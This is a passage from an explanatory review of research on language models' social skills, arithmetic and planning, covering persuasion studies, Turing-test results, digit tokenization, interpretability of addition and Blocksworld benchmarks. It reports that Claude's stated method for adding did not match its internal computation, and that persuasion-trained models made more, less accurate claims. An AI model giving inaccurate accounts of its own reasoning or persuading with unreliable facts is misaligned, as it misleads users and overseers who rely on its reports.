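All nine models had trouble identifying hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the younger colleague felt hurt, but the experts' answer was dissatisfaction. In English, no model identified more than 38% of hidden emotions. Most models also overestimated the risk of suicide when the signals conflicted, such as when someone complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

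These low scores don't contradict the 81% in the earlier study. Lv and colleagues required an exact match with one of 62 emotion labels, or with several for mixed feelings, and their main results compare the models only with each other. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one item, a groom cheats at his bachelor party, and the bride later asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist, but many sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom.

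Every model, including the American ones, scored lower in English than in Chinese on the questions with fixed answers. The researchers had chosen the emotion labels partly for their relevance to Chinese, so the English version may be a worse test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, judged the replies. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it came third in Chinese and seventh in English. The researchers chose it after comparing several candidates with professional counsellors, and they made it harder for long replies to win. But a model's preferences are still a substitute for those of people in distress, who did not take part. The claim that emotional skill consists of separate abilities is plausible and fits the other evidence. The exact ranking is less reliable, and newer versions have replaced most of the models.

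### Passing as human

Turing's imitation game tests conversation directly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people, some students and others recruited online, play a version close to Turing's. Interrogators questioned a person and a machine side by side for five minutes.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to act like a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time. Interrogators were therefore right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, far below the 70% maximum Turing predicted. They were evidently not just guessing, because random guesses would have been right about half the time.

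Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. GPT-4o, also without a persona, got 21%, slightly below ELIZA's 23%. Post-training makes chatbots polite and helpful by default, and interrogators had learned to recognise that manner. A model had to be less polished to pass as a person, much as Turing had proposed that a machine make deliberate mistakes.

Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and personal experiences. Few tried to catch the machine with logic or arithmetic, so the test mainly measured social fluency. The conversations also lasted only five minutes, and a model that can pass as a human stranger for that long may not be able to convince someone over the course of a friendship.

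### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than empathy because researchers can check whether people change their minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Post-training designed for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while adapting the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims in conversation, and those claims were less accurate.

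The result complicates the idea that persuasion is an emotional skill. A machine that wins an argument by producing facts faster than anyone can check them is somewhat like Čapek's robots, who could recite an encyclopedia. The loss of accuracy resembles the one in the Oxford study, although the models there were trained for warmth.

Comparing AI with expert persuaders is a more demanding test. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Frey and Osborne had listed persuasion among the abilities that would protect jobs from computers, but it no longer does, at least in typed conversation.

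### The same reply with a different label

People judge a reply partly by who they think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people. The advantage shrank when recipients learned that an AI had written the message.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, but people who were told that a human had written them found them more empathetic and supportive. The difference was largest for replies that expressed care or shared the person's feelings, and smaller for those that mainly showed understanding. Even people who thought a human was replying gave lower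 ratings if they suspected that AI had helped.

Labeling replies as AI or human doesn't always reverse the ranking. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained crisis-line workers. Raters found GPT-4's more compassionate even when they knew which were which, but they were judging replies to someone else's troubles. When participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues wanted emotional support for themselves, they usually chose to hear from a person.

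## Why language models made mistakes in arithmetic

Language models learned both arithmetic and how to console people from the same text. They did arithmetic badly even though they run on computer chips, which almost never get a sum wrong. The chips multiply and add the model's parameters and numbers that represent pieces of text, and none of these calculations is the sum the user typed. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion of these operations to produce one token, about two for each of its parameters.

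To add numbers, a pocket calculator converts each key press into binary digits, stores the number in memory and then applies a built-in operation (Boykis, 2024, *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*). A language model has no similar built-in way to pass the text "34957" to the adding circuits of the computer it runs on, so it has to learn to turn the text of a question into the text of an answer.

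### Turing's sum from right to left

To add 34957 and 70764, the sum from Turing's imitation game, schoolchildren start with the units and move left, carrying a 1 whenever a column adds up to 10 or more.

| Column | Total | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 3 + 7 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
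| Hundred thousands | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correct sum of 34957 and 70764 is 105721. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens into the hundreds gets 9 + 7 = 16 there instead of 17, and so writes 6 instead of 7. They still carry a 1 into the thousands, so every other digit is right. The result is 105621, the answer Turing's witness gave.

### The same sum from left to right

A language model writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right, starting with the digits that depend on all the others. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000. Adding 1 to the last digit of the first number changes every digit of the answer, so the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

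Tokens add another difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide a long number into groups of three digits, counting from the left, so the sum becomes 349|57 + 707|64 and the answer 105|721. The token "349" stands for 349 hundreds and "707" for 707 hundreds, but "105" stands for 105 thousands. Adding the first tokens gives 1056. Adding the second tokens gives 121, and carrying the 1 from the hundreds place raises 1056 to 1057. The network then has to put 105 in the first token of the answer and move the 7 into the second. If it loses the carry, the first token is still correct and the mistake appears in the fourth digit, as it did in the answer Turing's witness gave.

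Grouping the digits from the right avoids this problem. In 34,957 + 70,764, the right-hand groups add up to 1,721, so 721 stays and the 1 carries to the left-hand groups, giving 34 + 70 + 1 = 105.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of both models addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, after eight solved examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help, so the improvement didn't come just from having more tokens.

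GPT-3.5 did worst when the answer was longer than either of the numbers being added, as in Turing's sum, though Singh and Strouse didn't test numbers that short. Without commas, it got only 8.25% of these sums right. In nearly all the ones it got wrong, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The wrong digit was often off by more than 1, so a lost carry can't be the whole explanation. The model could easily add commas itself, and when told to repeat the sum with them before answering, it did almost as well as when the sum already had them.

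### Accuracy by number of digits

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported the earliest well-known arithmetic scores. OpenAI gave the model 2,000 problems of each kind and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) includes the scores without examples.

| Problem | No examples in the prompt | Several solved examples |
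|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 correctly answered fewer than one in ten five-digit sums like Turing's, even when given examples. The model's size made a large difference. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions.

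GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the model's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions used to test it and found only 17 of them. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which a memorised table of answers would not produce.

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, reports that accuracy in arithmetic closely follows how often the numbers in a problem appear in text. A model may have seen 24, the number of hours in a day, millions of times without ever seeing a particular sum that includes it. Singh and Strouse cite a similar finding, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at converting Fahrenheit to Celsius than at nearly identical calculations that people rarely need. They found no strong effect of this kind when they checked long additions themselves, but they had to estimate how common the numbers were because OpenAI had not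 released its training data.

By 2023, language models had become much better at addition but were still poor at multiplication. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, which was among the better results. ChatGPT scored 5.43% on five-digit ones, according to figures quoted in Marcus's *Math is hard*.

### A fixed amount of computation for each token

A language model makes one pass through all its layers for each token it produces. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers to produce the word "sorry" as it does to produce the first digits of a product.

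Multiplication takes more steps as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred, plus additions and carries. A layer of the model can do many calculations in parallel, but some steps depend on the results of others. A model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps has to complete them all within a fixed number of layers.

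Writing out the steps lets a model do more computation before it answers, because each token it writes gives the network another pass through its layers. The model can also work through the columns of digits from right to left and then copy the answer from left to right.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks of this type can in principle represent exact addition, so none of this proves that a network can't add in one pass. But training doesn't seem to find a method that works reliably for numbers of every length.

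Written steps also bring a risk of their own, because one wrong step usually spoils the answer. If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, then

probability of a correct answer after n steps = (1 − p)^n

A model with a 1% chance of error per step finishes 20 steps correctly about 82% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37%. Dziri and colleagues proved a version of this for long multiplication. They assumed that a model sometimes gets a row of the working wrong but always adds the rows correctly. Wrong rows rarely add up to the right total, so the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the numbers get longer. The proof requires the error rate to stay at some fixed level above zero. A model that checks its working can greatly lower that rate and handle much longer problems before errors become likely.

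### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features influenced the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "near 36" with "near 60" and arrived at "near 92".
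- The other path found the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrived at "ends in 5", much as a person recalls 6 + 9 = 15.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them. So a user can't rely on such an explanation to find out what the network did.

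The last-digit feature was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding and that the network had learned something more general than a list of sums.

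But these were favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The two paths also wouldn't be enough for Turing's sum, because an estimate near 105,700 and a final digit of 1 would fit 105,701, 105,711 and 105,721.

Models also need a way to compute the middle digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that several models process units, tens and hundreds along separate paths, even when all three digits belong to one token.

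### Heuristics and rotations

Some researchers describe a model's arithmetic as a collection of individually unreliable heuristics. According to a summary by Bie and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that a sum activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that each make the right answer more likely. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned general rules for adding two numbers.

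Some researchers describe addition in language models as rotation. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. A dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, shows how this helps with addition. The digit 7 is at 252 degrees and 4 is at 144 degrees. Together they make 396 degrees, which is one full turn plus 36 degrees, so the dial points to 1, the last digit of 11. Dials that turn more slowly can keep track of larger numbers.

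The two descriptions may be compatible, since a network could use rotations to carry out some of its heuristics. For example, turning a dial with ten positions would give the last digit of a sum, which is what Claude's last-digit path computes.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives some further support for rotations. The paper tested methods for reading the first digit of a model's answer from the network's activity before the model wrote it. A method that looked for the digit's position on a circle worked well, and a simple linear method failed. But two methods that didn't assume a circle also worked.

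Dials would also help explain why multiplication is so much harder than addition. The network can add two numbers by turning each dial separately. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) proved that multiplication has no such shortcut. The network has to combine information from many dials for both numbers, which amounts to long multiplication.

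Bolton and colleagues found a pattern in the multiplication errors of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average. The model seems to have retained the approximate size of the answer and whether the tens digit was odd or even, but lost the digit itself. Similar models from Meta and Google did not show the odd-even pattern, so it can't be a general feature of how language models multiply.

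### Better ways of handling digits

The most direct remedy is to write numbers in a form the network can process more easily. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on numbers split into units, tens, hundreds and so on. The model became good at four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, which it did very badly without the splitting. Multiplication remained difficult. Explaining the same format to GPT-3 in a prompt, without further training, made its results worse.

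Many later models use a separate token for each digit, which keeps the columns aligned between the question and the answer. Long numbers then take more tokens, and the model still writes the leading digits first.

Kreitner and colleagues gave every number a single token. Inside the network, each token contains the number's binary digits in the standard format that computers use for decimals. In effect, this restored the direct link between a typed number and its value that a calculator has. Small networks trained with this format learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. However, the researchers tested the idea in a network with 117 million parameters, and it may not work as well in a large model that also has to write ordinary text.

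### Written working and calculators

Early attempts to teach models written addition often failed on longer numbers. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), researchers trained the language model DeBERTa on 1,000 addition problems with numbers of up to five digits, with every step written out. It solved nearly all new problems of that length and none of the longer ones. The model had learned a procedure for short sums, whereas a child who can add five-digit numbers this way can normally add six-digit numbers too.

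Reasoning models are much better at arithmetic after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Kreitner and colleagues tested models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. They ran each model both with little or no reasoning and with a lot of it. The table shows how often the answer was exactly right.

| Model | Addition and subtraction, little or no reasoning | Addition and subtraction, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, long reasoning |
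|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% |

The researchers told the models not to use calculators or programs but could not verify that the companies' systems complied, so the scores for GPT-5 and Gemini may be too high. GPT-5 also used far more tokens to achieve its improvement, averaging 8,749 per multiplication with long reasoning, compared with 21 with minimal reasoning. Some models improved much less. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that written working helps only if the model gets the intermediate sums right.

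Bie and colleagues at Google tested language models on simple addition with numbers of up to 100 digits. They asked for just the answer, and counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Every model they tested without a tool, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

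Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5:

- **Misalignment:** the model added the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places.
- **Close carries:** the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

The size of the misalignment often matched the number of digits in a token. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a number, it usually shifted it by three places, while Gemini, which appears to read one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. But models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers into single digits does not fully solve the problem.

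Accuracy on the close carries roughly followed the (1 − p)^n rule. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 close columns. If a model got 2% of them wrong, it would get all 15 right about 74% of the time.

A calculator or a short program avoids most of these difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when Bie and colleagues let it run code, because it usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition. It still made occasional mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches", since a model that has to stop for every calculation can't use numbers freely while it works on a larger problem. This limitation matters for an engineer's model that has to do thousands of calculations, but much less for someone adding up a bill.

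All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may well be more accurate.

### Whether a calculator is the right comparison

People are bad at mental arithmetic too, and Boykis points out that this is why they have long handed calculation to other people and to machines. After the French Revolution, the government hired human computers to produce huge tables of logarithms. The project was never finished, but it helped to inspire Charles Babbage's calculating machines. A model that must give only the answer is like a person who has to call out the digits from left to right without paper. Very few people could multiply two 15-digit numbers that way, so GPT-5's 14% looks remarkable.

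Marcus rejects this kind of leniency. He discusses MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples, which got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, far more than ChatGPT. A pocket calculator, he points out, would get all of them right without any training. He thinks the model does well on problems similar to its examples but never learns what multiplication is. GPT-5's 97.8% on longer numbers suggests that he underestimated how accurate a language model could become by writing out its working. He is still right that even this accuracy is too low for work in which every digit matters.

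A calculator is still the fair standard for the claim that language models inverted the image of the logical robot, because people expected such a robot to match one. Boykis adds that people expect things that look alike to behave alike, and typing 2 + 2 into a chatbot looks much like typing it into a calculator. A person with pencil and paper is a better comparison for judging whether a model can reason about numbers, and the best reasoning models now do well by that standard.

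Even so, the models' mistakes are often unlike a person's. People tire, lose their place and forget to carry, and they usually find longer sums harder. Singh and Strouse found that the number of carries made little difference to GPT-3.5, and Bie and colleagues found that models were sometimes better at longer sums than at shorter ones. A person may well forget to carry a 1, as Turing's witness seems to have done, but is unlikely to keep getting the fourth digit wrong in long sums.

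## Why language models struggled to plan

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal without breaking any rules. As in long multiplication, each step depends on earlier ones. But the school method of multiplication dictates every step, while a planner has to choose its actions, and an action that looks helpful can make the goal harder to reach.

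Researchers often test planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. A hand moves one block at a time. It can't lift a block that has another on top of it, or put a block on one that is already covered.

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C looks like a good start because it achieves half of the goal at once. But A is now under both of the other blocks, and the only way to free it is to take B off again. The shortest plan is:

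1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Moving C to the table achieves neither half of the goal, so only someone who looks ahead can see why it should come first.

### Writing a plan and searching for one

A classical planner, a program in the tradition of STRIPS, solves such a puzzle by searching. It tries legal actions and returns to an earlier position when a sequence of them fails. A language model asked for a plan writes one directly. Each move it writes stays in the text, and it can write the next one without working out where the blocks are.

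*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2023) gives an example of a failed plan. GPT-4 had to rearrange a tower of five blocks and wrote a plan of six moves. The second move puts block 3 on block 5, and the fourth illegally puts block 2 on block 5 as well. The plan would have worked if the fourth move had put block 2 on the table instead.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 suggested moves and judged how promising each unfinished plan was, and a search program chose which plan to extend. GPT-4 ranked the plans reasonably well but often failed to recognise when one had reached the goal, and most runs ran into the 200-second limit. The method solved one of 20 Blocksworld problems, whereas GPT-4 had solved six without the search, by writing out a plan after seeing an example.

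### Blocksworld with the names changed

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned Blocksworld into a standard test for language models. The model is given the rules in English and one solved problem, and must write a plan for another. A program checks every action and accepts any plan that works, even if it wastes moves. The 600 problems have only three to five blocks. GPT-4, which the researchers tested after its 2023 release, solved 206 of them, or 34%.

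GPT-4 also did badly at a simpler task. When given a starting position and a list of legal actions, it correctly described the resulting position only 32% of the time. A model that can't work out where the blocks are can't reliably tell whether its next action is legal.

In a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers replaced words such as "block" and "pick up" with misleading ones. The underlying problems stayed the same, and a classical planner solves both versions equally well. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a range of systems on both versions. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved without a worked example in the prompt.

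| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 |

People would find the disguised version harder too, but they could translate it back if they had a list of what the words meant. With such a list in its prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles, so it had evidently depended on the familiar wording of block puzzles.

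OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was much better at both versions. The researchers then replaced the misleading words with random strings, in case the standard disguise had appeared in the model's training data, and o1-preview still solved 37% of the problems. It did worse on longer problems, solving 24% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised only 27 and wrote out a full plan for 54.

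The improvement was expensive. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, thinks models like GPT-4 recall approximate plans rather than work them out. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) distinguishes knowing about planning from producing a plan that someone can carry out. For example, a model asked to organise a wedding may correctly list the venue, the caterer and the invitations, yet have the couple confirm the number of meals before any guest has replied. A reader who only checks that the list looks sensible will miss the mistake.

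*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes having the model suggest a plan and a separate program check it against the rules and report any errors. The model then tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Kambhampati wants the checker to be separate because a model that can't follow a plan also judges plans poorly. On PlanBench, GPT-4 assessed other plans correctly only 59% of the time.

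The evidence supports his proposal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam and Sreedharan, 2023) found that GPT-4 alone averaged about 12% success across several kinds of problem, and that feedback from a checker helped. With such feedback, a model later reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld test. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) reported a smaller gain on a travel-planning test with constraints such as budgets, where checkers raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%.

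The success of o1-preview weakened Kambhampati's account of what models do, and he and his co-authors called the model an "approximate reasoner" rather than a retriever. The case for checking plans still held, since o1-preview gave no guarantee that they were valid. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that a checker improved the results of o1 models too.

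Liu and colleagues' LLM+P leaves all the planning to a classical planner. GPT-4 only translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and the planner's solution back into English. This raised the success rate from 30% to 90% on Blocksworld and from 50% to 100% on a set of problems about robots carrying objects between rooms.

Most of the remaining failures were translation mistakes, such as leaving out a fact about the starting position. LLM+P solved none of a set of problems about painting floor tiles, partly because GPT-4 failed to record which tiles were connected. LLM+P also needed a translated example to copy. As with STRIPS, a person had to write what each action required and changed.

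Liu and colleagues tried the system on a real robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4's own plan was to take the bottle to the pantry and then go back for the can, which required 31 units of travel. The classical planner produced a route that dealt with the can on the way and required 22.

### How errors add up

Some researchers argued that language models would always fail at long plans because small errors accumulate, as they do in long multiplication. If one mistake ruins the plan, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete only about 36% of its 50-step plans. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

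Errors often cluster in the hardest problems. If a model writes ten plans of 50 steps each and makes ten mistakes in total, its accuracy is 98% per step. If all ten mistakes are in the same plan, the other nine are perfect and the success rate is 90%, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent.

Correcting mistakes makes a similar difference. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it completes 50 steps about 90% of the time. In Blocksworld, a legal but unhelpful move is easy to undo: someone who has put B on C too early can take it off again.

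But the model has to detect the mistake. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists poor recovery from blocking moves and losing track of the position among the reasons earlier models failed on problems with more than a few blocks. So the argument is fairly accurate for a model that never checks its work, but it doesn't set a limit for language models in general.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that reasoning models also broke down on longer puzzles. The researchers, who worked at Apple, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller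 one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

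Length alone did not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes at least 31 moves, but it failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing might be rarer on the web, so the model might have seen fewer examples of it.

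*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the tests. The clearest error was in the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The researchers had counted every such case as a failure. A revised version of the Apple paper omits these cases and notes that the models already struggled with three pairs, which is solvable.

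Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. But by his own estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. He suggested that they stopped early by choice, and quoted one that cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move came after about 40 moves. Stopping early would leave an answer incomplete, but it would not explain an illegal move.

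When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the models had probably seen this common exercise many times. Still, a person who could write the program but lost their place somewhere in the 32,767 moves would seem able to reason.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they avoided long answers by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, the model failed at about eight disks. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, but had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are legal.

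The critics were therefore right about the impossible puzzles and only partly right about the length of the answers. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd test of planning, because each move is easy to choose once a player knows the method. The difficulty is in following the routine without a slip, as in long multiplication.

### Planning results in 2026

The best models have since become good at planning puzzles. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including deliveries, lifts and Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. A later version added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners tested, had up to 30 minutes for each problem.

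| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names. It often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, so it may have remembered how to solve them. But it solved only seven fewer problems in total across the four kinds it never recognised, which is hard to explain by memory alone. For Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, a simple method that always works.

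One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. A model that didn't repair its mistakes would need to get about 99.96% of its steps right to have a 50% chance of writing such a plan.

Classical planners still use far less computing power and are better at finding the shortest plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu. Some language models have not caught up. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the terms that describe the blocks' positions, and the success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%.

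All of these problems come with a complete set of rules, and every action has exactly the effects specified. Organising a conference or running a software project is different, because some rules are unwritten and circumstances change. Researchers usually measure such tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a high score on Blocksworld is weak evidence that a model can do them.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) kept the formal rules but had models act as well as write plans. It gave four models 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do. When a model wrote the whole plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When models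 acted one step at a time, and any illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%.

Acting should have been no harder than planning, because a model could have written a full plan first and then carried it out. It could also have safely checked the current situation before each action. The models seldom did so, and most of their failed attempts ended with an illegal action.

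## How training on checkable answers changed the profile

OpenAI's o1-preview solved almost every ordinary Blocksworld problem in PlanBench, and the o1 models, which OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024, made similarly large gains in mathematics. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

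OpenAI credited reinforcement learning but gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that the training signal comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method an improvement on training with human ratings because it doesn't need people's feedback. That advantage exists only where a program can check the answer.

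### One round of training

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the method on a model called R1-Zero straight after pre-training, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly by chance.
2. A program checks every solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of test cases.
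3. Each solution gets a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failures less probable.

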